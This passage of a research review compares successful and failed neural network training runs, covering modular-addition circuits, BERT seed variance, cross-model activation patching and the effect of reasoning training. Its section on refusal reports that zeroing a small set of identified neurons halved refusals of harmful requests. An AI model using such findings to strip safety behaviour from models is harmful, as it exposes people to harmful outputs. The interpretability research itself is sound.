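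Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked the same question about mathematical groups, which are collections of operations that can follow one another. One of their groups is the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must compute the result of doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Six basic ways of doing this are useful here, and each could support its own circuit. The simplest assigns +1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, which narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. The main network used only this circuit and one based on 4 × 4 matrices, so anyone who studied that network alone would have seen two of the six possible circuits.

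Across 50 seeds, networks varied in which circuits they learned and how many. They most often learned two, and one of the six circuits never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks show *weak universality*, learning circuits from the same family, but not *strong universality*, which would require them to learn the same circuits.

Later work has disputed what the circuits compute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues (2024) analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found no matrix multiplication. Those networks sorted the reorderings into subsets called cosets to narrow down the answer. The 2023 explanation had passed its removal tests, but these evidently didn't settle which algorithm the network was running.

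### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that neural networks can learn more than one algorithm even for modular addition. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. The transformers with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues called the *clock*. Those with fixed attention appeared to use a new algorithm, the *pizza*.

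The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 6 and 10 + 12 both give 10. The midpoint of 4 and 6 lies towards 5, and the midpoint of 10 and 12 lies towards 11, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Every pair that adds up to 10 has its midpoint on this line, so the line identifies the answer. A network can find the line using absolute values, which a multi-layer perceptron computes easily, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply.

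The pizza method works poorly on pairs of opposite numbers. For example, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 33%. With three circles it was 91%, and with six it was 100%.

Researchers can also use the weak spot to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the right answer should depend on the distance between the two inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock network. On a scale from 0 (strong dependence) to 1 (none), the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, the networks shifted from pizza to clock, with some apparent hybrids in between.

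Both algorithms need numbers arranged in circles, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles as a robust regularity across seven studies, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. But only 34% of that study's one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of its deeper ones, met its strict criterion for circularity. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those networks to future work.

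### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the division into clocks and pizzas. They examined hundreds of networks and looked at all the neurons with the same frequency together. The input to a typical first-layer neuron is roughly

cos(angle of *a* + *φ*) + cos(angle of *b* + *ψ*)

where *φ* and *ψ* are constants that the neuron has learned. They prove that if the two constants are equal in every neuron, the group of neurons can contain only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the pizza's midpoint at twice the distance from the centre. In networks with ordinary attention, the constants were nearly equal too. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published turned out to contain a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory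 but does not arise in practice.

Their appendix contains some evidence that the two kinds of network do use different algorithms. The two kinds still differ significantly on every reported measure, and the gap is large on one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues designed, although individual networks overlap. In networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also respond to a wave in *a* + *b*, which requires the kind of multiplication that defines the clock. The 2023 division was probably too sharp, but "the same algorithm" is also a little too strong, because the two kinds seem to share a main component and differ in what they add to it.

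McCracken and colleagues find more unity by describing the algorithm more abstractly. Their description is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. Because 113 is prime, it can't be split into factors like this, so the networks use an approximate version. Frequency 14 favours 8, 0, 105 and other numbers a few steps of eight away, and each further frequency favours a different set. Only the right answer does well in all of them.

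This description fitted transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. McCracken and colleagues grant that the circuits can still differ greatly, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. The dispute is therefore partly about how much detail an explanation should include. A diagnosis that the failed network does not combine information from several frequencies could hold for every pair of failed and successful networks, while a diagnosis that it lacks frequency 14 depends on which successful network the researcher picked.

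### Sufficient but not necessary

Suppose one successful network uses circuit A, a second uses circuit B, and a third uses both, with either circuit enough on its own. A fourth network has neither and fails. A researcher who compares the first network with the fourth finds that only the first has A, that removing A breaks it, and that adding A to the fourth repairs it. These results show that A is sufficient, given the rest of the network. They don't show that A is necessary, because the second network works without it.

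If the researcher had started with the third network, the removal test would have missed A, because B would have kept the network working. A search for a circuit shared by all three successful networks would have found nothing. The failed network lacks both A and B, and the researcher needs several successful networks to discover this. Comparing one successful network with the failed one is enough to repair the failure, but not to justify a safety check that treats the absence of A as proof that a network can't do the task.

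### One network, many explanations

Even a single network may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output.

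Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical operations, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping internal values had exactly the effect expected under one of the algorithms. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

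As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one interpretation.

XOR is an extreme case, however, because it has only four possible inputs. An explanation can fit all four by luck much more easily than it could fit the 12,769 problems of addition modulo 113. Many of the 85 circuits may also overlap heavily. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, though they could not search the whole network.

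They suggest two ways to respond. Researchers could hold explanations to a stricter standard, for example by requiring each one to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Or they could accept several explanations, as long as each lets them predict and control the network. The second approach suits a researcher who wants to fix a failed network, because a repair can work even if it is based on one of many explanations that fit.

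## Grammar rules: training runs that differ only in their random seed

Networks trained on modular addition with different random seeds learned different circuits but still got the right answers. In language tasks, the seed can also determine whether a network learns the right rule.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The classic example uses BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that is tiny by current standards. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

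On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences designed to catch copies that used the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the first does not imply the second. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. Each type of trick sentence had about 1,000 examples, so luck in the choice of sentences could account for only a few percentage points of that range.

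Even the best copy, though, scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The contrast is between models that nearly always take the shortcut and models that take it less often, not between models with and without a grasp of grammar.

### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) got a much sharper split by training small transformers from scratch on artificial English. In one task, the network turns a statement into a question, so "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules would produce this question. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front, while the *hierarchical rule*, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

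Every question in the training data fits both rules, but the rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network's accuracy on sentences of this type therefore shows which rule it follows, with 100% for the hierarchical rule and 0% for the linear rule. Every network scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

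A second task in the training data, copying statements, strongly influenced which rule the networks learned. Some of these statements had a *centre-embedded* clause, one that sits between a subject and its verb, such as "who doesn't sing". Qin and colleagues trained networks with 50 seeds on each version of the data. When no copied statement had a centre-embedded clause, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them had one, most networks learned it. This is probably because nearby words predict a verb's form well unless a clause separates the verb from its subject, in which case the network has to track which verb belongs to which noun. The networks evidently applied what they learned from copying to forming questions.

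With a mixture of the two kinds of statement, the seeds parted ways. Some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, some settled on the linear rule, and others kept swinging between them, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by testing the network every 2,000 training steps:

total variation = average of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous test|

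Training lasted 300,000 steps and included 150 tests. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007. A run that jumps between 20% and 80% at every test has a total variation of 0.6. In these mixtures, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, while the unstable ones could end anywhere in that range.

Stable training doesn't always mean that a network has found a general rule. When the copied statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, training was stable because the networks memorised those structures, but they could not handle new ones. With roughly 5 to 20 structures, the runs became unstable, and with 50 or more, they reliably settled on a rule.

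Paired comparisons can mislead when the behaviour of the two runs is still swinging. The "successful" and the "failed" network may be the same kind of network observed at different moments, and the labels could be reversed 2,000 steps later. Before comparing their internals, a researcher should check that the difference in behaviour also holds at nearby points in training.

### Can a straight line join two runs?

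Two seeds that behave differently might have found separate solutions, or stronger and weaker versions of one solution. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the 100 BERTs by blending the weights of two models:

blended weights = *α* × (weights of A) + (1 − *α*) × (weights of B)

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. If the error stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same *basin*, a region of weights where the error is low. If the error rises in between, a barrier separates them. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same starting point share a basin.

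The BERTs did not all connect well to each other. Models that resisted the word-overlap shortcut connected well among themselves, and so did models that relied on it, but barriers separated the two groups. Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by the height of these barriers and found a group of 88 and a group of 12. On sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the large group averaged 30% accuracy and the small group 10%. On the standard test, the averages were 84.4% and 83.9%.

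They measured the barriers on ordinary sentences and got a similar result using only the training examples. A developer could therefore tell that two runs have learned different things without knowing which inputs will expose the difference.

It is less clear that one group succeeded and the other failed. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept", and models that did well on sentences like this tended to be in the *small* group. The large group seems to have learned a different shortcut, accepting any complete clause from the first sentence as implied. That shortcut does at least require some knowledge of syntax.

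Blending weights also can't identify which mechanism differs. The split may be specific to BERT, because RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining, relied less on the word-overlap shortcut, and its runs formed no clear groups.

### Shortcut and grammar share the same heads

Failed runs may contain a shortcut circuit and successful runs a separate grammar circuit. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for separate circuits inside a single fine-tuned BERT. They searched for small sets of attention heads and layers that could reproduce the full model's answers when everything else was replaced with its average activations. Searches with different seeds found different subnetworks. Twelve subnetworks, each with half of the parts removed, all scored within three points of the full model on the standard test, but their accuracy on "if" sentences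 like the one about the artist ranged from 4% to 50%.

Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including much smaller subnetworks that failed on nearly all the trick sentences. Chance can't explain this, because if twelve subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number common to all of them would be 144 × 0.3¹², which is less than 0.0001. Four of the nine heads link words that occur in both sentences, as the word-overlap shortcut requires.

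Bhaskar and colleagues then removed heads from the full model:

| Heads removed | Standard test | Swapped subject and object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Most important of the nine | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% |

So the heads that seem to cause the shortcut are also essential for avoiding it. The same nine heads were present before the model began to handle trick sentences, and it improved by adding more heads that use their output. A developer who blamed the word-overlap heads for a failed run and deleted them would make the model worse. Looking for what the successful model has added is more useful. However, Bhaskar and colleagues studied subnetworks of one model rather than pairs of seeds, so the idea that the failed BERTs lack these additional heads is only an inference.

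The best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies reached only 66%, compared with the 86.7% in the table. Some of the failed copies may have stopped training too early, since they had only three passes through the data, and Bhaskar and colleagues note that models learn to handle trick sentences long after their standard accuracy has levelled off. Juneja and colleagues argue against this, because models deep inside one group moved further into it as training continued. But they observed this on a different task, in runs that also lasted three passes.

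### Suppressing a mechanism during training

During BERT's original training, which consists of filling in hidden words, some attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this *syntactic attention structure* in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They found the word to which a head links each word most strongly, then measured how often the two are grammatically related. The pattern appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model became much better at telling correct sentences ("These patients respect themselves") from incorrect ones ("These patients respect himself").

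The order of events suggests that the pattern helps the model learn grammar, but the strength of the pattern had no significant correlation with the grammar score across 25 BERTs pretrained with different seeds. A researcher with only those 25 models might have dismissed the pattern.

Chen and colleagues settled the matter by changing what training rewards:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically related words)

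A positive *λ* suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. They trained three seeds for each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Error on hidden words | Grammar test | General language tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

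When the pattern was suppressed, the models' grammar never improved suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, but this is a little too strong. The suppressed models still scored 17 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 24 points for normal models. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it needs.

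The experiment may also explain why the 25 seeds showed no correlation. A model may need some syntactic attention to learn grammar but not benefit from having more. If all 25 models had enough, the differences between them would not affect their grammar scores. Encouraging the pattern did not improve the grammar score, which fits this explanation.

Suppressing the pattern during training gives stronger evidence that it helps a network learn grammar than finding it absent from a failed run. The pattern could be a by-product of learning grammar, in which case a run that failed for some other reason would lack it too. Removing the pattern from a finished network gives better evidence, but the result is still ambiguous because the rest of the network developed alongside the pattern and may break without it, even if grammar could have developed in its absence. A network that never had the pattern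 has all of training to find another way to learn grammar, so any remaining deficit means that the other ways are worse or harder to find.

However, the penalty may have disrupted something else closely tied to syntactic attention, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Penalising attention between the same number of unrelated words would be a useful control. The seven-point drop is also only about twice its standard error, because each setting had three seeds.

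Timing also mattered. When the researchers lifted the penalty early, the pattern appeared quickly and more strongly than usual, but the sharp rise never came when they lifted it late. A repair test can therefore fail because it comes too late, even if the diagnosis is right.

### Odd runs in pretraining

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so few researchers have done it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) brought together 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed usually made little difference to average scores but more to individual answers. On multiple-choice questions, the agreement between two models of the same size was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

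Only two runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size. Their training error spiked and their final scores were low. To find out when these runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues used a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The method computes simple statistics of the weights throughout training, such as their overall size and spread, and fits a statistical model that sorts the saved networks into a few states. The normal runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to earlier ones.

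The outliers left the usual path well before their scores dropped, but this had limited use as an early warning because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably. With the full histories, the states explained 99% of the variation in final scores at the largest model size, but this figure is based on ten runs and depends mostly on the two outliers. Weight statistics can also show that a run has gone wrong without showing which computation the model lacks.

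Hu and colleagues found that how much the seed matters depends heavily on the training recipe. All 40 of their training runs of a standard image classifier followed the same path. When they removed two components that make training smoother, runs with different seeds took different paths. Stabilising the training of networks on modular addition made the seed matter less and shortened the delay between memorising and generalising. A developer whose runs fail on some seeds may therefore be able to fix the problem with a more stable recipe, without finding the mechanism the failed runs lack.

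### How many runs are enough?

Before explaining a difference between two runs, a researcher should check that it is real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning BERT's base and large versions 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The base version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs. With an unlimited supply of test sentences, the standard deviation would have been an estimated 0.21 points, so most of the apparent difference between seeds came from the particular sentences in the test. For the large version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the difference was real.

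The next problem is coincidence. Suppose a researcher compares one successful run with one failed run and checks 1,000 internal features. Suppose also that each feature is present in a random half of all runs and has nothing to do with the outcome. The chance that a given feature is present in the successful run and absent from the failed one is ½ × ½, so about 250 irrelevant features will look like the missing mechanism. With *n* runs of each kind, the expected number of false matches is 1,000 × (¼)ⁿ:

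| Successful and failed runs, each | Expected false matches |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 250 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.02 |

On these assumptions, about eight runs of each kind are enough to make a perfect match convincing. A search through 30,000 features would need about ten of each. Real features vary in strength and often vary together, so these numbers are rough.

Collecting enough failures can take many training runs. The small group of BERTs made up 12% of the runs, so a researcher would need about 67 runs to get eight of them, and a set of five runs would include none of them more than half the time. On another of Juneja and colleagues' tasks, judging whether sentences are acceptable English, only one run in 48 differed from the rest. At that rate, getting eight unusual runs would take nearly 400 runs.

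A small sample of seeds can show that the seed matters without showing how often training fails. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects are the same. With their best model, most seeds scored nearly 100% on unfamiliar kinds of object, but one seed in five did much worse. With so few seeds, the true failure rate could easily be 5% or 50%.

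Training with more seeds makes coincidental differences between successful and failed runs less likely, but separating a cause from a by-product requires an intervention. An intervention also needs far fewer runs if the researcher chooses the mechanism in advance. If suppressing the mechanism has no effect, the chance that three runs with it suppressed will all score below three normal runs is 1 in 20. With five of each, the chance is 1 in 252.

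## Refusal, reasoning and unlearning: is the mechanism absent or unused?

Researchers can retrain BERT with one mechanism suppressed, but doing the same with a large language model usually takes too much compute. Instead, they tend to patch finished models, copying activations from a model that has a behaviour into one that lacks it. If the behaviour appears, the second model must already have been able to use the copied activations. Patching is therefore a natural way to test whether a mechanism is absent or merely unused.

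### Patching from one model into another

Unlike ordinary activation patching, which stays within one model, patching between models copies activations from a *donor*, which has the behaviour, to a *receiver*, which does not:

1. Run the donor on an input and store the activations of some chosen components, such as ten attention heads.
2. Run the receiver on the same input, and overwrite the activations of the same ten heads with the stored ones.
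3. Let the receiver compute the rest of its answer with its own weights.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and score the answers.

If the answer is longer than one token, the researcher repeats the first three steps for every token. Each component, such as a head, must also do a similar job in both models. This is usually a safe assumption when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

The result is the recovery ratio from the repair test, which is the share of the gap between the two models that the patch closes. If the receiver gets 66% of questions right, the donor gets 82%, and the patched receiver gets 78%, the recovery ratio is (78 − 66) / (82 − 66) = 0.75.

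The main weakness of the method is that late activations may carry the answer instead of the mechanism. Suppose the donor can name the capital of Mongolia and the receiver cannot. Copying the donor's activations at the last layer will make the receiver output "Ulaanbaatar", for a recovery of 1, but the receiver only turned the donor's answer into a word. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, copied the entire residual stream at a single layer. This amounts to joining the donor's early layers to the receiver's late ones, so the donor does more of the computation when the patch is made at a later layer.

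The most common control is to patch the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers, which should have a much smaller effect. Another is to run the donor on a different question. If the receiver then answers the donor's question, the patch carried an answer. If it answers its own question correctly, the patch carried something more general.

Researchers can also patch in both directions, to install a behaviour and to remove it. Sharma and Trivedi found that some behaviours appeared and disappeared at similar depths, but others needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove. A patch that removes a behaviour at some layer therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour is located there, since the later layers may be unable to undo the patch. Researchers should also check that the patched model still writes sensible text. Sharma and Trivedi tested six pairs of base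 and aligned models, and in one pair they excluded about half of the patched model's responses from their scores because they were empty, repetitive or otherwise useless.

### Entity tracking: the same heads, working better

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used patching between models to explain why fine-tuning on arithmetic made a language model better at identifying which object was in which box. They gave models a list of the contents of seven boxes, in the form "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". Llama-7B, a base model from Meta, was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although the task has no obvious connection to arithmetic. A third version, fine-tuned on conversations, was right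 67% of the time, so fine-tuning in general wasn't enough.

They first looked for the circuit in the base model. For each list, they made a second one with different boxes, objects and question. They then copied activations from the model's run on the second list into its run on the first, one path at a time, and kept the paths where this most lowered the probability of the right answer. After pruning, the circuit had 72 attention heads in four groups.

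To find out what the heads carry, they used pairs of lists like these:

- "The key is in Box P, the lamp is in Box R, the coin is in Box T. Box P contains the"
- "The shirt is in Box D, the brick is in Box E, the plate is in Box H. Box H contains the"

Prakash and colleagues then copied some heads' activations from the second run into the first. The answer should change from "key" to "plate" if those heads carry the object itself, or to "coin", the third object in the first list, if they carry its position in the list. About 70% of the heads in the two middle groups carried the position, and all the heads in the last group carried the object. So the model finds the object's position in the list, sends that position to the end of the text, and uses it to fetch the object. The first group seems to collect information about each part of the list, but the researchers could infer this only from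 where its heads attend.

They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, with every other attention head replaced by its average activation:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Random heads alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 1% |

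Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models mainly use the base model's circuit, because it reproduces 88 to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. But most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 66% to 82% in Goat-7B, where the old circuit alone reaches 73%, so that circuit accounts for only 44% of the improvement. The rest depends on other heads. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so it is a little more accurate to say that the fine-tuned models use the same mechanism with more heads than to say that they use the same circuit.

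The random control is also easy to pass. Choosing one of the seven objects at random would give 14%, so a score near 0% means that the random sets left the model too damaged to do even that.

Patching between models showed which step had improved. When Prakash and colleagues copied the activations of the last group of heads, which fetch the object, from an arithmetic model into the base model, the base model reached the arithmetic model's full accuracy. But those activations already contain the object, which is the answer. Copying the activations of the heads that send the position gave a smaller but still substantial improvement, and this result is more informative because the base model's own heads still had to use the position to find the object. It is good evidence that the base model could already use better position information and that fine-tuning supplied it.

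### Refusal: safety neurons

Base models seldom refuse harmful requests, so developers train them to refuse. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the network this training needs. They fine-tuned each of three models with about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) on ordinary conversations, then gave it safety training on pairs of better and worse answers. This let them compare the base, conversation and aligned versions of each model.

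A neuron here is a single unit inside a multi-layer perceptron. To choose neurons, Chen and colleagues had the conversation model respond to a set of prompts. Both it and the aligned model then read the same responses, and the researchers compared each neuron's activation in the two models:

change score = √(average of (activation in aligned model − activation in conversation model)²)

They kept the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, which is 3 to 6% of the total depending on the model. Then they patched these neurons from the aligned model into each of the others, refreshing the activations for every new token. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the answers, with lower scores for safer ones. These are the results on the main set of test prompts, with the recovery calculated from the published scores:

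| Receiver | Before | After patching | Aligned model | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, conversation | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 1.02 |
| Mistral, conversation | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, conversation | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2, base | 2.2 | −7.2 | −11.8 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, base | −1.6 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, base | 1.1 | −8.1 | −13.6 | 0.63 |

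Chen and colleagues report that about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of safety performance. This is true of the conversation models if "performance" means the patched score divided by the aligned model's score, which for Gemma is 12.6 / 13.6, or 93%. But Gemma was already at 60% on that measure before any patching. Patching closed about two thirds of the gap between the unpatched and aligned scores in the base models, and 71% to 82% of it in the conversation models on two harder sets of prompts, which is still a large effect for so few neurons.

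Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect, which rules out the idea that any large patch makes a model safer. But it doesn't show that the chosen neurons are specifically about safety. Chen and colleagues picked the neurons whose activations had changed most, so a random neuron's activation will usually be closer to the receiver's own, and replacing it does little. A stricter control would patch neurons that changed just as much during some unrelated training. The researchers' results suggest that the name "safety neurons" is too narrow, because many of the same neurons, with different activations, also mattered most for helpfulness.

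The study's training method only multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor and leaves the original weights unchanged. This keeps the neurons comparable across models, but safety training could not create new neurons, so the patching experiment could not have found that safety depends on them. The study does show that turning existing neurons up or down is enough to make a model much safer, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of the components needed for this. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, might work differently.

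Some of the 20,000 patched activations may encode a decision to refuse, because the donor processed the request and everything written so far with all its safety training in effect. In that case, the receiver did not need to recognise the request as harmful.

### A different way to choose the neurons

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) describes *contrastive neuron attribution*, a method that finds the 0.1% of neurons whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless requests. The method compares two kinds of prompt in one model, rather than two models on the same text. Herring et al. applied it separately to the base and fine-tuned versions of eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

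In the fine-tuned models, setting these neurons to zero reduced refusals of harmful requests by more than half in six of eight cases. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than a percentage point on average, so the damage was quite specific to refusal. This removal test, which the study of safety neurons did not emphasise, indicates that refusal depends on these neurons.

The base models also had neurons that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, in similar late layers, but zeroing them made little difference to refusal. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing distinction into a "refusal gate". If so, the base models can already detect harmful requests but lack the connection from detection to refusal.

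The removal result is weak evidence for this, however, because six of the eight base models refused less than 15% of the requests even before the removal, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. The largest Qwen model refused most often, and its rate fell from 35% to 21%. That is a relative fall of 40%, slightly larger than the 36% fall in one of the fine-tuned models. Perhaps the Qwen model's pretraining text included conversations in which an assistant refused.

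Amplifying the neurons is a better test, since a base model has plenty of room to refuse more. Herring and colleagues report that this changed what the base models wrote about but never made them refuse. For this comparison they show outputs from two base models answering one question, so it would be good to see the same test on the full set of prompts.

This result need not conflict with the study of safety neurons, in which patched base models became much safer, because the interventions differed. At every token, Chen and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with fresh ones from an aligned model, and they did so in about 50 times as large a share of the neurons. Herring and colleagues only scaled up activations that the base model had computed itself. A base model that can recognize harmful requests and write refusals, but has nothing connecting the two abilities, could respond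 to the first intervention and not the second. Neither study tested that connection directly.

### Reasoning: supplying the moment as well as the move

The same question applies to reasoning, a skill developers want models to have. The extra training that reasoning models receive might teach them to reason, or it might teach them when to use skills they already have. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argue for the second possibility in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

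They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on a reasoning model's activations, which sorted the sentences in its chains of thought into a few types of step. For each type, they computed a steering vector for the base model. They then had the base model solve problems while running the reasoning model on the same text. When the reasoning model's activations indicated that a certain type of step should come next, they added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

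They tested three base models and four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, one at primary-school level and one from competitions. Steering left the base model's weights unchanged and, in the best case, closed 91% of the gap to the reasoning model while affecting only 12% of the tokens.

This is a strong result, but "up to 91%" is the figure for the best pair, and the steering supplies at least two things that the base model didn't have. One is the vectors, which the researchers optimised to reproduce the reasoning model's text. A handful of fixed vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must be doing most of the mathematics. But the optimisation probably matters, because in the study of backtracking mentioned earlier, a vector that researchers averaged from activations did not make the base model backtrack.

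The other is the timing. Suppose the base model makes an arithmetic slip, the reasoning model notices, and a vector for checking or backtracking switches on in the next sentence. The base model has now received a hint that something has just gone wrong, so it may do better without being able to find mistakes itself. Adding the vectors at random moments measures how much the timing contributes, and adding random vectors at the right moments measures how much the vectors' content contributes.

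Venhoff and colleagues would accept part of this, since they claim that reasoning models learn when to reason. The disagreement is about what knowing when requires. If it requires only a rough habit, such as checking the result before answering, the base model lacked very little, but if it requires an ability to notice one's own errors, the base model lacked a large part of what people usually mean by reasoning.

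### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Another comparison shows that a model may need to use a skill occasionally before training can strengthen it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two language models with about 3 billion parameters each, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 8 can make 33 as (8 + 3) × (5 − 2). Both models received the same *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Qwen improved to about 60% accuracy, while Llama levelled off at about 30%.

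Gandhi and colleagues examined what the models wrote before this training and found that Qwen sometimes checked its work and backtracked from dead ends, while Llama rarely did. This offers a simple explanation, because reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that a model produces.

Qwen and Llama differ in pretraining data, architecture and many other ways, so comparing them proves little by itself. Repairing Llama gave much stronger evidence. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a small number of worked examples that showed these habits, a step they call *priming*, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After this, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, while examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text did not help. The improvement therefore came from the habits rather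 than from longer answers or correct solutions. Further pretraining on mathematical text rich in the same habits also let Llama catch up.

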